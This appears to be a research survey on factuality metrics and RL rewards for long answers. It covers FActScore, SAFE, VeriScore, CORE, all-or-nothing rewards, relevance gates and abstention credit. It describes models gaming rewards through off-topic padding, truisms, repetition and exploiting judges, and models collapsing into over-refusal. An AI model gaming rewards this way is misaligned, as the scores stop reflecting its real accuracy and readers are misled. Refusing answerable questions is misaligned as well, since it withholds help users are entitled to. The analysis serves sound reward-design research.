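A factuality metric already splits an answer into claims rather than judging it as a whole, so it could also check whether each claim helps answer the question. Designers have tried this since 2023 and disagree about whether the check does more good than harm.

### A label that the automatic score left out

For FActScore, Min and colleagues had annotators label each claim in the biographies as irrelevant, supported or not supported. Annotators marked a claim irrelevant if it clearly had nothing to do with the request and should be cut without checking. They compared the other claims with Wikipedia to decide whether they were supported. The last column of the table shows what the scores would have been if irrelevant claims had been left out.

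| Model | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | FActScore | Without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 71.5% | 85.4% |

The published scores are consistent only with counting irrelevant claims as failures, just like unsupported ones. This lowered PerplexityAI's score by about 14 points.

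Some of these claims were irrelevant because they depended on an earlier mistake, not because they were padding. For example, if a biography wrongly gives an actor a part in a film, the film's release date is irrelevant too. Claims that were irrelevant in their own right were rare in the InstructGPT and ChatGPT biographies but common in PerplexityAI's, because PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

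The automatic version of FActScore has no label for irrelevant claims. It uses a language model to judge whether each claim is true or false, so a true claim can count as supported even if it is off-topic. Because training needs an automatic score, the reward never included the penalty for irrelevance.

### The dispute between SAFE and VeriScore

SAFE, a metric that Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, brought the check back in automatic form. As Amatya and colleagues describe it, SAFE extracts claims, rewrites them to resolve vague references, and then checks whether they are relevant. (Elsewhere in the same paper they list SAFE among the metrics that ignore relevance, which doesn't fit this description.)

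VeriScore appeared a few months later without a relevance step. According to Amatya and colleagues, its designers, Song and colleagues, objected that SAFE's relevance check also removed many verifiable claims and so undermined the measurement of factuality. Song and colleagues also objected that both older metrics treat every claim as verifiable. VeriScore therefore filters claims only by whether they can be checked, so general facts about garden design pass.

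The objection is sound when the metric is used to measure how often a model says false things. A false statement on a side issue can still mislead a reader, and a metric that discards it as irrelevant misses the error. When used as a reward, however, VeriScore gives the model credit for every true claim it adds about a side issue. A designer could address both concerns by counting only relevant claims in F while leaving all claims in T. True digressions would then no longer raise the score, but false ones would still lower it.

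It is also unclear how many claims SAFE's relevance check removes in practice. When Amatya and colleagues ran SAFE on 190 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it found 46.0 claims per answer, of which 30.5 were supported and 14.7 were not. The remaining 0.75 were presumably labeled irrelevant. If so, the check discarded less than 2% of the claims, so it can't have removed many checkable claims or much padding in this test.

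Researchers still use VeriScore without a relevance step. *Only Say What You Know* uses it with GPT-5 running the pipeline, and *VeriFastScore* builds on it because VeriScore covers more kinds of text than the older metrics.

### CORE: keeping only informative, non-repeating claims

The filter that Jiang and colleagues built against truisms and repetition, called CORE, runs between extraction and verification, so it works with FActScore, SAFE or a similar metric. It has four steps:

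1. Weight each claim by how informative it is. A model estimates how probable the claim is for someone who knows only generic statements, such as that the subject is a person, exists and is famous. The weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a claim with probability 0.9 gets 0.1 and one with probability 0.001 gets 6.9.
2. Compare the claims in pairs and mark each pair in which one claim follows from the other.
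3. Check each claim against the sentence it came from, because extraction sometimes produces claims that the sentence doesn't make.
4. Choose the set of claims with the highest total weight, subject to two limits: it may contain no marked pair, and at least a fixed share of its claims must follow from their source sentences.

Subtracting a small amount from every weight makes the weights of pure truisms negative, so the program leaves them out. The metric then verifies the chosen claims and counts each equally.

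The weights also keep a model from earning credit by covering every possibility. If a model doesn't know how a coin landed and says both "heads" and "tails", one claim is true and plain precision is 50%. If extraction also yields the combined claim that the coin landed heads and tails, CORE picks that claim, because it is less probable than the two separate claims taken together. The combined claim is false, so the score is 0.

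Jiang and colleagues tested CORE on the models they had trained to write obvious or repetitive text. The table compares biographies from two of these models, both tuned from the small open model Mistral-7B-Instruct, with Mistral's normal ones.

| Metric | Normal answers | Trivial facts | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| FActScore with CORE | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
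| SAFE | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| SAFE with CORE | 61.3% | 29.6% | 14.5% |

With CORE, the normal answers scored highest again, and their scores fell only slightly. SAFE's relevance check didn't prevent this exploit, probably because "Joe Biden exists" is about Joe Biden.

In another experiment, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies, then appended sentences from the tuned models. Adding fewer than ten of these sentences raised a corrupted biography's FActScore above the original's. With CORE, the corrupted version never scored higher than the original.

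None of these tests included a change of subject, which only CORE's optional relevance factor could catch. Jiang and colleagues report no separate result for this factor, and their formula may not work as they intend. An irrelevant claim gets a weight of zero, so the program can include it without changing the total. Anyone using CORE against off-topic padding should remove such claims explicitly.

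### Giving important claims more weight

Metrics that don't count claims have a similar weakness. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics that compare a summary with its source document. They took summaries containing an error and appended random sentences from the source, which were true but unimportant. For four metrics, this often raised the score as much as correcting the error did. Ramprasad and Wallace recommend training metrics to take importance into account.

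Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, use a metric called VITAL that computes precision over only the claims vital to answering the question. GPT-4o labels each claim as vital, okay or less important to the answer, whether or not the claim is true. To test the metric, they had GPT-4o falsify or remove the most important piece of information in otherwise normal answers. The table gives the results for questions with a single correct answer.

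| Measure | Normal | Key information wrong | Key information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
| Precision over vital claims | 72.8% | 48.7% | 72.2% |
| Share of vital facts covered | 52.4% | 36.7% | 27.5% |

Precision over vital claims is very sensitive to wrong answers but not to missing ones. An off-topic response is an extreme case of a missing answer, and it may contain no vital claims, which leaves the precision undefined. The metric in the last row, a form of recall, is sensitive to missing answers. It compares the response with a list of vital facts that GPT-4o drew up from reference documents.

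*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) also measures recall against a list of facts from retrieved documents, but grades importance more finely. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps to answer the question) and from 1 to 5 for salience (how central it is to the topic). The fact's weight is the sum of the two ratings, after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A fact rated 5 on both scales gets a weight of 2, one rated 3 on one scale and 2 on the other gets 0.75, and one rated 1 on both gets 0. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total weight of all the facts.

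An answer can't raise this recall with facts about soil types unless soil types are on the list. But Jafari and colleagues leave precision unweighted, so padding can still raise a combined score. The two ratings also overlap, because the prompt defines salience as importance for answering the question, which is close to relevance. The retrieved documents may also cover too little. The metric gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a precision of 8.0% on biographies, while the two studies that trained this model measured 25.9% and 35.1% with VeriScore.

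*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) weights both precision and recall by the importance of each claim, and measures importance by how many models make the claim. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus each answer the question, and a program merges their claims into one list. A claim gets a weight of 4 if all three models made it, 3 if two did and 2 if only one did. Weighted precision is the weight of an answer's supported claims divided by the weight of all its claims.

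Ning and colleagues compared the resulting F1 score with human ratings on 50 questions and found a correlation of 0.70 (p = 0.036). These figures are consistent with a correlation across nine data points, one for each model they evaluated, so the estimate is imprecise. Ning and colleagues don't report the correlation for an unweighted score, which leaves it unclear how much the weights helped.

### A worked example, and a loophole

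The Curie biography from the first section has three supported claims and one false one. Suppose each claim has a weight of 4, and the reference list has a total weight of 60. The model now adds six true facts about Warsaw that appear in none of the reference answers. The description of MAD-Fact doesn't give a weight for such claims, so the table shows two possibilities.

| Measure | Original | With six facts about Warsaw |
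|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| F1@26 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Weighted precision, unlisted claims weigh 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Weighted precision, unlisted claims weigh 1 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Weighted recall | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Padding leaves weighted precision unchanged only if claims missing from the reference answers get zero weight. Most invented details are also missing from those answers, so a reward based on this metric would stop rewarding padding but would leave most hallucinations unpenalized. If the model added six invented details about Curie's childhood instead, plain precision would fall to 0.30, but weighted precision would stay at 0.75.

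A metric can avoid this by judging a claim's relevance from its content, as if the claim were true, rather than by whether it matches a list. An invented school for Curie is then relevant but false, so it lowers the score, while a true fact about the Vistula is irrelevant and doesn't raise it. VITAL's labels and the filter that Amatya and colleagues used both work this way.

### What a relevance filter removes from real answers

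When Amatya and colleagues recomputed VeriScore's precision with this filter, it fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, their set of general fact-seeking instructions.

| Training method | Biographies | Alpaca-Fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% → 28.3% | 61.8% → 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% → 29.4% | 62.1% → 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% → 28.4% | 59.8% → 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% → 23.7% | 58.2% → 47.1% |
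| Xilun Chen and colleagues' method | 34.2% → 30.1% | 62.4% → 47.1% |

The filter changes which model scores best. On Alpaca-Fact, Xilun Chen and colleagues' method has the highest precision in the table before filtering and ties for the lowest afterwards. On biographies, it moves from third to first.

Part of the drop in precision comes from the choice to count irrelevant claims as failures, as FActScore's human annotators did. On Alpaca-Fact, the filter removed 20% of the untrained model's supported claims, and precision fell by about the same proportion, which can happen only if the irrelevant claims stayed in T. If the filter had also removed them from T, precision would have fallen by at most about 5 points, judging by the average claim counts.

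The human audit mentioned earlier suggests that the filter was also too strict. The 300 claims came equally from the five trained models and the untrained one. The two annotators, both co-authors of the paper, worked independently and saw the question and the surrounding sentences but not the automatic labels. When they agreed on a claim's relevance, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The drops in precision are therefore upper bounds. If the 55% holds for all removed claims, the true drops are closer to 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on Alpaca-Fact.

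People also find the distinction hard. The two annotators gave the same relevance label to 84% of claims, but they would have agreed on about 66% by chance because most claims were relevant. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.54. The language model agreed with each annotator about as often as they agreed with each other, so a better model might not filter claims much better unless someone first defines relevance more precisely.

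Another way to exclude digressions is to restrict the evidence. Amatya and colleagues rechecked each biography against its subject's own Wikipedia article, which is unlikely to confirm general facts about garden designers. The untrained model's supported claims fell from 12.0 to 5.5 per answer, compared with 10.6 under the relevance filter. Most of the lost claims must have been about the right person but missing from the article, so restricting the evidence is a poor substitute for judging relevance.

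### When is a true digression useful?

In a biography of Marie Curie, the sentence "Warsaw was under Russian rule when she was born" is about a city and an empire, but it helps explain why she studied at a secret Polish university and then left for Paris. A reader who asked only where she was born might find it unnecessary.

Under the audit's rules, it would probably count as irrelevant in both cases. A claim is relevant if it gives information the question asks for about its subject. For a biography, that includes anything about the person's life, family, work or legacy. A claim is irrelevant if it is mainly about something else, such as a related place or event, or if it adds detail nobody asked for. Annotators who were unsure had to choose "irrelevant". These rules work well for the Diego Suarez answer, but they exclude background needed to understand a relevant fact.

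How much a relevance filter discards depends on which of VITAL's three labels it keeps. Normal answers to single-answer questions contained 22.4 claims on average: 4.3 vital, 7.7 okay and 10.4 less important. A filter that kept only the vital claims would discard 81% of them, while one that also kept the "okay" claims would discard 46%. For open-ended requests such as biographies, the figures are 61% and 22%. Wanner and colleagues had asked for paragraph-length answers, so some of the non-vital claims were what the user wanted. They also point out that biographies have no clear order of importance, since nobody has established whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation.

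Extracting claims makes relevance harder to judge, because a relevant sentence can break into fragments that look like filler. In an answer about the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore extracted bare song titles as claims and labelled them supported. A judge that is given only "Come to Jesus" can't tell that it belongs to a list of Smith's singles. One answer in Wanner and colleagues' data yielded the claim that a song "is a song", which GPT-4o marked as less important. Judging whole sentences avoids this problem, but then a sentence that mentions Suarez once can pass the filter even if it also contains several facts about soil and climate.

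A graded weight probably suits background information better than a yes-or-no label. With Jafari and colleagues' ratings, the sentence about Russian rule might get a 3 for relevance and receive some weight, while a fact about the Vistula would get a 1. But finer grades also give annotators more to disagree about.

### Training on a filtered score

Amatya and colleagues suggest, as future work, rewards that credit only claims that are both relevant and supported. One of the methods they tested, *FactAlign* (2024), may already come close. It evaluates answers with SAFE's procedure and, according to Amatya and colleagues, also trains on SAFE's score, treating an answer as good if its F1@100 is above the model's own average. If FactAlign's training pipeline kept SAFE's relevance step, the score it trained on left out claims judged irrelevant.

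The results give little sign that this check reduced padding. In the SAFE test described above, the released *FactAlign* model made slightly more supported claims than its base model (32.4 against 30.5) and fewer unsupported ones (12.0 against 14.7). The remaining claims, presumably the irrelevant ones, numbered 0.85 against 0.75. A check that removes so few claims can hardly have affected the training. The score also sets K at 100, so it keeps rewarding extra facts until an answer contains 100.

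A stricter filter would greatly change the incentives. In the earlier group of four answers about an obscure garden designer, the honest attempts earned 0.41 and the essay on garden design earned 0.93. If F counted only relevant claims, the essay would earn 0, and GRPO would reinforce both honest attempts and discourage the essay.

This protection depends on leaving the irrelevant claims in T. Suppose the filter removes them from T as well but misses one of the essay's supported claims. The reward is then 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50, which is more than the honest attempts earn. If the filter had a 2% chance of missing each of the 26 supported claims, it would miss at least one in about 41% of such essays. With all 27 claims left in T, missing one would give a reward of only 1/28, or 0.04.

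Leaving rejected claims in T makes the filter's mistakes about useful background more harmful, because each wrongly rejected claim lowers the reward. By the rule derived earlier, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of earning credit exceeds the answer's current reward. Under the filter, a claim earns credit only if it is both supported and judged relevant. If an answer already earns 0.90, adding a claim that is certain to be supported still lowers the expected reward when the filter has more than a 10% chance of rejecting it. The model would therefore learn to cut background mainly from answers on subjects where it is usually accurate, even though the background in those answers is the most likely to be correct.

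A model trained this way could also replace digressions with empty statements about the right person. "Diego Suarez was a garden designer who worked with plants" would pass a relevance check and might well be judged supported. CORE's informativeness weights were designed for statements like this, so a reward would probably need to filter for both relevance and informativeness.

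## Which other changes to the reward remove the incentive?

Designers who don't want to judge the relevance of every claim can change how they reward facts. Tong Chen and colleagues stopped rewarding extra facts. Other researchers withhold part of the reward until an answer passes a test, or give the model an incentive to admit that it doesn't know.

### One point for an answer without errors

Tong Chen and colleagues give an answer a reward of 1 if a checking model finds nothing in it that contradicts a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. The model compares the answer with the eight passages from those pages that best match it. It checks the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims, so training runs two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

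Under this rule, a long answer can't earn more than a short one, and every added claim is another chance to fail. Suppose a model adds ten facts to an error-free answer of twelve claims, and each new fact has a 98% chance of passing. Its chance of earning the point falls to 82%, whereas its expected F/(T + 1) would have risen.

| Model | False claims in long answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
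|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9% → 37.5% | 54.7 → 53.9 | 18.7 → 17.9 | 87.2 → 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% → 37.7% | 41.7 → 43.0 | 12.6 → 12.5 | 86.1 → 84.7 |

Both models made fewer false claims than the versions trained with VeriScore, and judges liked their answers about as much as before. Qwen3-8B's biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6), so nearly all the lost claims were false. Heavy padding would probably have raised the number of correct claims, unless filler replaced relevant facts one for one.

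The AlpacaEval score stayed stable partly because Tong Chen and colleagues stopped training if any of their general benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, fell by more than 10%. The VeriScore run lost far more than that even with an early stop, so the comparison still favours the all-or-nothing reward.

*Only Say What You Know* later reran the same reward, with less encouraging results. The average F1@K of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to 68.1, but that of Qwen3-8B barely changed, from 65.6 to 65.8. Removing false claims while keeping the true ones should raise F1@K for any K. With the original paper's average counts for biographies and K = 26, F1@K would rise from 0.31 to 0.43. In the rerun, the score on biographies only went from 39.9 to 40.1, so the benefit seems to depend on details of the training.

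### An off-topic answer can still earn the point

The checker is instructed not to count omissions as errors and to accept information that the web pages don't mention. An essay on garden design would therefore get a reward of 1 as an answer about Diego Suarez. The essay wouldn't have to be true, since pages about Suarez are unlikely to contradict a false statement about soil.

In the earlier group of four answers about an obscure garden designer, both honest attempts would probably earn 0, because more than half of their claims lack support and a single contradiction is enough to fail. The essay would earn 1 if the pages don't contradict its one unsupported claim. The abstention would also earn 1, though it earned nothing under F/(T + 1). GRPO would then reinforce the essay and the abstention equally. When the model can't answer a question, writing an essay would no longer earn more than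 abstaining, but it would still be rewarded.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty keeps the trained model's answers close to the original model's. It grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the original's, and a weight β sets its strength. In theory, fully optimizing an all-or-nothing reward with this penalty multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. So if the original model's passing answers included ten relevant ones for every off-topic one, the trained model's would too.

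The all-or-nothing reward helps prevent off-topic answers to questions the model can answer, but it does much less for obscure subjects. Suppose the original model's 100 answers about the garden designer include 92 biographies with errors, 2 short flawless biographies, 3 abstentions and 3 flawless essays on garden design. The 92 biographies with errors fail, and the other eight answers pass. Complete optimization would remove nearly all the failing answers and keep the proportions among the rest, so the essays would grow from 3% of answers to 37.5%. Real training stops far short of this. With the same small β, F/(T + 1) would in theory make almost all the answers essays, so the all-or-nothing reward is still an improvement.

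Tong Chen and colleagues compared penalty weights and found that a weak one (β = 0.001) let the model earn the reward with very short, uninformative answers, which lowered its AlpacaEval win rate. Tripling β prevented this. Yet their main run on Qwen3-8B used the weaker setting and lost only 0.8 points, so the safe value must also depend on something else, perhaps the model or when training stops. Wang and colleagues' similar reward, described in the first section, also made answers much shorter.

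A binary reward can still encourage padding. In one variant, Tong Chen and colleagues gave a point to any answer with a VeriScore of at least about 0.5, and quality fell again. They attribute this to the metric's sensitivity to style, but the threshold also gives the model a reason to pad. An answer with 12 supported claims out of 28 fails, but adding five supported filler claims brings it to 17 out of 33, which passes. Another variant replaced the binary reward with the checker's rating from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in styles that the checker rated highly.

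### What if every answer fails?

All-or-nothing rewards have a weakness in GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same question. Tong Chen and colleagues sample eight answers per question. If each has a 5% chance of being free of errors, all eight fail in about two thirds of groups, and the model learns nothing about accuracy from those groups. The problem is worst for obscure subjects, where the model most needs to learn to hold back.

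Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) report such a stall in *SEVA*, although they were training a fact-checking model, not one that writes long answers. Their model had to produce evidence, reasoning and a verdict in a fixed format, and it earned a reward of 1 only if the verdict was right. It made no progress in 350 steps. A graded reward with separate marks for format, evidence and reasoning raised its score from 64.9 to 69.0.

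Their explanation, that nearly all answers in a group fail together, doesn't fit their own figures well. They put the initial success rate at about 37%, and at that rate all eight answers would fail in only 2.5% of groups. A more likely cause is that a yes-or-no verdict is easy to guess, so answers with poor reasoning were often rewarded. Long biographies of obscure people better illustrate the problem Yuan and colleagues describe, because a model can't get thirty facts right by luck.

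Groups in which only one answer passes may be a bigger risk for relevance than groups in which none do. If seven biographies contain errors and the eighth answer passes because it is about garden design, its reward is about two and a half standard deviations above the group's mean. The version of GRPO that Tong Chen and colleagues use divides by the standard deviation, so training strongly reinforces the off-topic answer.

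### Making relevance a condition

With a gate, an answer earns the factuality reward only if it passes another test. For off-topic padding, the natural test is whether the answer addresses the question. An answer that fails gets no factuality reward, however accurate it is. The relevance bonus discussed earlier is weaker because it is added to the factuality reward, so a high factuality score can make up for losing it.

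The next table applies a perfect gate to the same four answers.

| Answer | Reward without gate | Reward with gate | Difference from the mean with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topic (each of two) | 0.41 | 0.41 | +0.21 |
| Off topic | 0.93 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | −0.21 |

The gate can remove the incentive without being perfect. If it passes both honest attempts but misses some changes of subject, the essay's expected reward is 0.93 times the miss rate. That exceeds the reward for an honest attempt only if the miss rate is above about 45%. An added bonus had to be worth more than 0.52 to remove the incentive. However, a model in training might learn which changes of subject get through, and a biography of a namesake could get through every time.

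A gate also does little to prevent padding in an answer that is mostly on topic. In the earlier example, the honest attempt padded with ten safe facts would still pass the gate and score 0.56, compared with 0.41 without the padding.

Multiplying by the share of relevant claims, instead of by 0 or 1, removes most of that gain. In this example, 28 of the 38 claims are relevant, and 0.56 × 28/38 is about 0.42, almost what the answer earned without padding. But if all the original claims are relevant, adding one safe filler claim still raises the reward exactly when fewer than half of them are supported. The incentive to pad therefore remains on the subjects where the model is least accurate. For example, an answer with 3 supported claims out of 28 could go from 0.10 to 0.27 by adding about twenty filler claims.

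Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark (2024, updated with improved judges in December 2025) uses a gate to evaluate finished models. Each answer must rely on a document supplied with the question. Judge models first disqualify answers that don't adequately address the user's request, then check whether the document supports the remaining ones, so a model can't score well with an accurate but evasive answer. This kind of check would exclude the garden essay, but an answer that meets the request and then digresses into other parts of the document could pass both stages.

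### Gates in training

Two papers from 2026 use gates in reinforcement learning, both for questions with short, known answers. In *LongTraceRL*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions that require linking facts from many documents. A correct final answer earns 70% of the reward. The other 30% depends on how many of the people, places and things in the intended chain of reasoning the model mentions. They add this part only if the final answer is correct, so that the model can't earn it just by listing names.

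With the gate, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 59.0 on five benchmarks, compared with 57.1 without it and 53.3 before training. Nianyi Lin and colleagues conclude that the model without the gate drifted towards listing names. Their training curves don't really support this, because that model mentioned fewer of the intended names than the gated model. Its total reward was higher, but that would happen even without such a drift if wrong answers can earn partial credit. The gate seems to have helped, though perhaps only by keeping the training focused on correct answers.

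The gate also limited length. The model's reasoning grew longer during training, until many attempts hit the limit before reaching an answer. Those attempts received no reward, and the model's reasoning then became shorter for a while.

In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) screen each answer for hedging, ambiguity and excessive length before checking whether it is correct, and give no reward to an answer that fails the screen. They added the screen because their model, which they trained to answer questions about entire books, often exploited the judge in early experiments. In one run the model still found a way to exploit the reward, so they tightened the length limit.

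Screening out hedges makes sense when every question has an answer in the book. When a user asks for a biography of an obscure person, it would penalize the model for admitting ignorance, which is what the user most needs it to do. Zhang and colleagues let the model express doubt in another way, by stating its confidence, and reward it more when that confidence matches its accuracy. Late in training, the model still marked only 30% to 40% of its wrong answers as low-confidence.

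The first version of *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse of a gate, rewarding facts only when the answer is wrong. A correct short answer gets 2 points whatever the reasoning contains. A wrong answer gets −1, plus a fifteenth of a point for each supported fact in the reasoning, up to a full point. The intention was to avoid punishing sound reasoning too harshly, but a model that doesn't know the answer can cancel the whole penalty by reciting fifteen supported facts.

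### Paying the model to admit ignorance

Even with a perfect relevance gate, a model that knows nothing about the subject does better by writing a biography full of guesses than by abstaining, which earns 0. In the example above, GRPO reinforces two such biographies. Credit for abstention is meant to give the model an alternative to guessing or earning 0.

*TruthRL* (Zhepei Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a short answer +1 if it is correct, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if the model says it doesn't know. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so it is better than abstaining only when p is above one half. The paper compares this with a two-way reward that also gives abstentions −1, which makes guessing better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. The table shows averages over four test sets, where the model had no documents to consult.

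| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The three-way reward removed most of the wrong answers, but it also lowered the share of correct answers by 6 to 10 percentage points compared with the two-way reward. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, the Qwen model abstained on 91% of the questions.

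In GRPO, the one-half threshold applies to each group, so an abstention scores above the group's mean whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Zhepei Wei and colleagues say that abstention is penalized in any group that contains a correct answer, but in a group with one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the abstention still scores above the mean. The model may then learn to abstain when it could have learned the correct answer from that group.

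Another tested variant gave a reward of +1 for abstaining only on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. This targets the reward better, but it requires known answers and a lot of sampling.

The all-or-nothing reward has a similar effect without a separate term, because an abstention makes no claims that could be contradicted. Tong Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and tested it on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The model abstained 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When they told it to make its best guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it hadn't lost any knowledge.

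### When refusing becomes the best policy

Too much credit for abstaining teaches a model to refuse nearly everything. In the later version of KnowRL that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, a correct answer earns 2, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is more than two-thirds sure. A small model that usually gets the questions wrong does best by refusing almost every time.

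In Amatya and colleagues' experiments, the model collapsed into refusals in every run that used the published code's learning rate or skipped the initial fine-tuning on example answers. One run with that fine-tuning and a different learning rate did not collapse, and the model refused only 0.2% of questions in the last fifth of training. The reward encourages refusal in all these runs, but whether the model collapses seems to depend on its starting point and the learning rate. The released KnowRL model, which declined 93% of the questions in the test described earlier, had apparently largely collapsed too.

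Credit for abstention is harder to set for long answers. The next table shows the four-answer example with an abstention credit of 0.45, first alone and then with a relevance gate that abstentions pass. Each entry is an answer's reward minus the group's mean reward.

| Answer | Credit alone | Credit and gate |
|---|---|---|
| On topic (each of two) | −0.14 | +0.09 |
| Off topic | +0.38 | −0.32 |
| Abstention | −0.10 | +0.13 |

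Without a relevance gate, the credit for abstaining would have to exceed 0.93 before abstaining scored higher than changing the subject. With a credit that high, the model would also score higher by abstaining on most questions it can answer well. Once a gate stops the off-topic essay from earning a high reward, the credit only has to exceed what a poor honest attempt would earn, and 0.45 is enough. The model then does better to abstain whenever it expects an honest attempt to earn less than the credit.

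The designer must also decide what counts as abstaining. All five off-topic answers that Amatya and colleagues printed admit to knowing little or nothing about the person. If a grader counted these as abstentions and the program added the abstention credit to their factuality reward, the model would be rewarded twice for the same answer. Under the three-way reward, they might earn 0, the same as a plain "I don't know", and the extra paragraphs wouldn't change the reward.

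### Leaving out only the doubtful parts

Refusing a whole biography also discards the facts the model does know. *Only Say What You Know* compared its method with models trained to abstain, and Qwen3-8B's average F1@K fell from 65.6 to 30.2 with abstention training.

The paper's own method, calibration-aware generation, teaches a model to withhold individual pieces of information. It doesn't use a reward. VeriScore rates each step of the model's reasoning, and a program labels the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that it relies only on the reliable steps and adds nothing new. The model learns from these examples to label its own reasoning and write its answer accordingly. A smaller model can then train further by matching a larger one that has already learned the method.

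Qwen3-8B's average score rose to 69.1 after the first stage and 70.6 after the second, while its final answers became 63% shorter. Since F1@K penalizes missing facts, most of what the model dropped must have been unsupported.

No reward counts the facts, so the model gains nothing by looking for filler. But the labels measure only truth, so filler already in the reasoning counts as reliable and can stay in the answer. In the untrained Llama model's biographies, Amatya and colleagues' filter classified about 1.4 of 27.6 claims as supported filler. If this method removed every unsupported claim and nothing else, the biographies would be shorter, but the filler's share would grow from 5% to 12%.

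### A preference score and a length penalty

Li and colleagues ask the base model each training question eight times, verify the claims in its answers against Wikipedia, and keep the supported claims as a checklist, after removing duplicates and unimportant items. The reward combines three factual scores whose weights add up to 1: the share of the checklist that an answer covers, its accuracy on the items it addresses, and the average truthfulness of all its claims. They also add a preference model's score with a weight of 0.1, a length penalty and a format reward.

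The checklist probably discourages off-topic answers more than the preference score does. Suppose the three factual scores have equal weights. A biography that gets six of ten checklist items right, gets two wrong and omits two scores 0.60 for coverage and 0.75 for accuracy. If its average truthfulness is 0.43, its combined score is 0.59. An essay on garden design scores 0 for both coverage and accuracy, so even with a truthfulness of 0.96, its combined score is only 0.32. With the truthfulness score alone, the essay would lead by 0.53, and a preference score between 0 and 1 could reduce that lead by at most 0.1.

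However, the checklist comes from the base model, so it can include that model's digressions. If some of the eight answers about an obscure designer drift into garden design, those facts will pass the Wikipedia check, and the filter for unimportant items has to remove any that don't matter to the question. When the model knows nothing about the person, these off-topic facts may be almost the only supported claims it produces.

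A length penalty limits how much filler a model can add. Adding one supported filler claim to an answer with 12 supported claims out of 28 raises F/(T + 1) by about 0.02, so a penalty of more than that per claim would stop the padding. The same penalty would apply to relevant facts and discourage the model from including them, especially the ones it is less sure of. It would also hardly discourage the model from changing the subject completely, since the off-topic essay in the example has 27 claims and the honest biography has 28.

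### The designs compared

Most entries in this table follow from how each design works, because few of the experiments measured these failures separately.

| Design | Off-topic padding | Truisms | Very short answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing reward | Extra filler earns nothing, but a wholly off-topic answer can earn 1 | Can earn 1 | Encouraged if the KL penalty is too weak | Possible, since an abstention earns 1 |
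| Relevance gate on F/(T + 1) | Blocks a detected change of subject but not filler in a mostly relevant answer | Pass if they concern the right subject | Discouraged by F/(T + 1), not by the gate | Unlikely, but the model may guess instead |
| Credit for abstention | Helps only if the credit exceeds what filler earns, or alongside a gate | No direct effect | No direct effect | The main danger |
| Calibration-aware generation | Not rewarded, but true filler can remain | Can remain | Answers get shorter, mostly by losing unsupported claims | Less likely, since the model withholds parts of an answer |
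| Checklist, preference score and length penalty | Discouraged if the checklist itself is relevant | Discouraged if the importance filter removes them | Discouraged by the coverage score | Discouraged by the coverage score, even when the model knows little |
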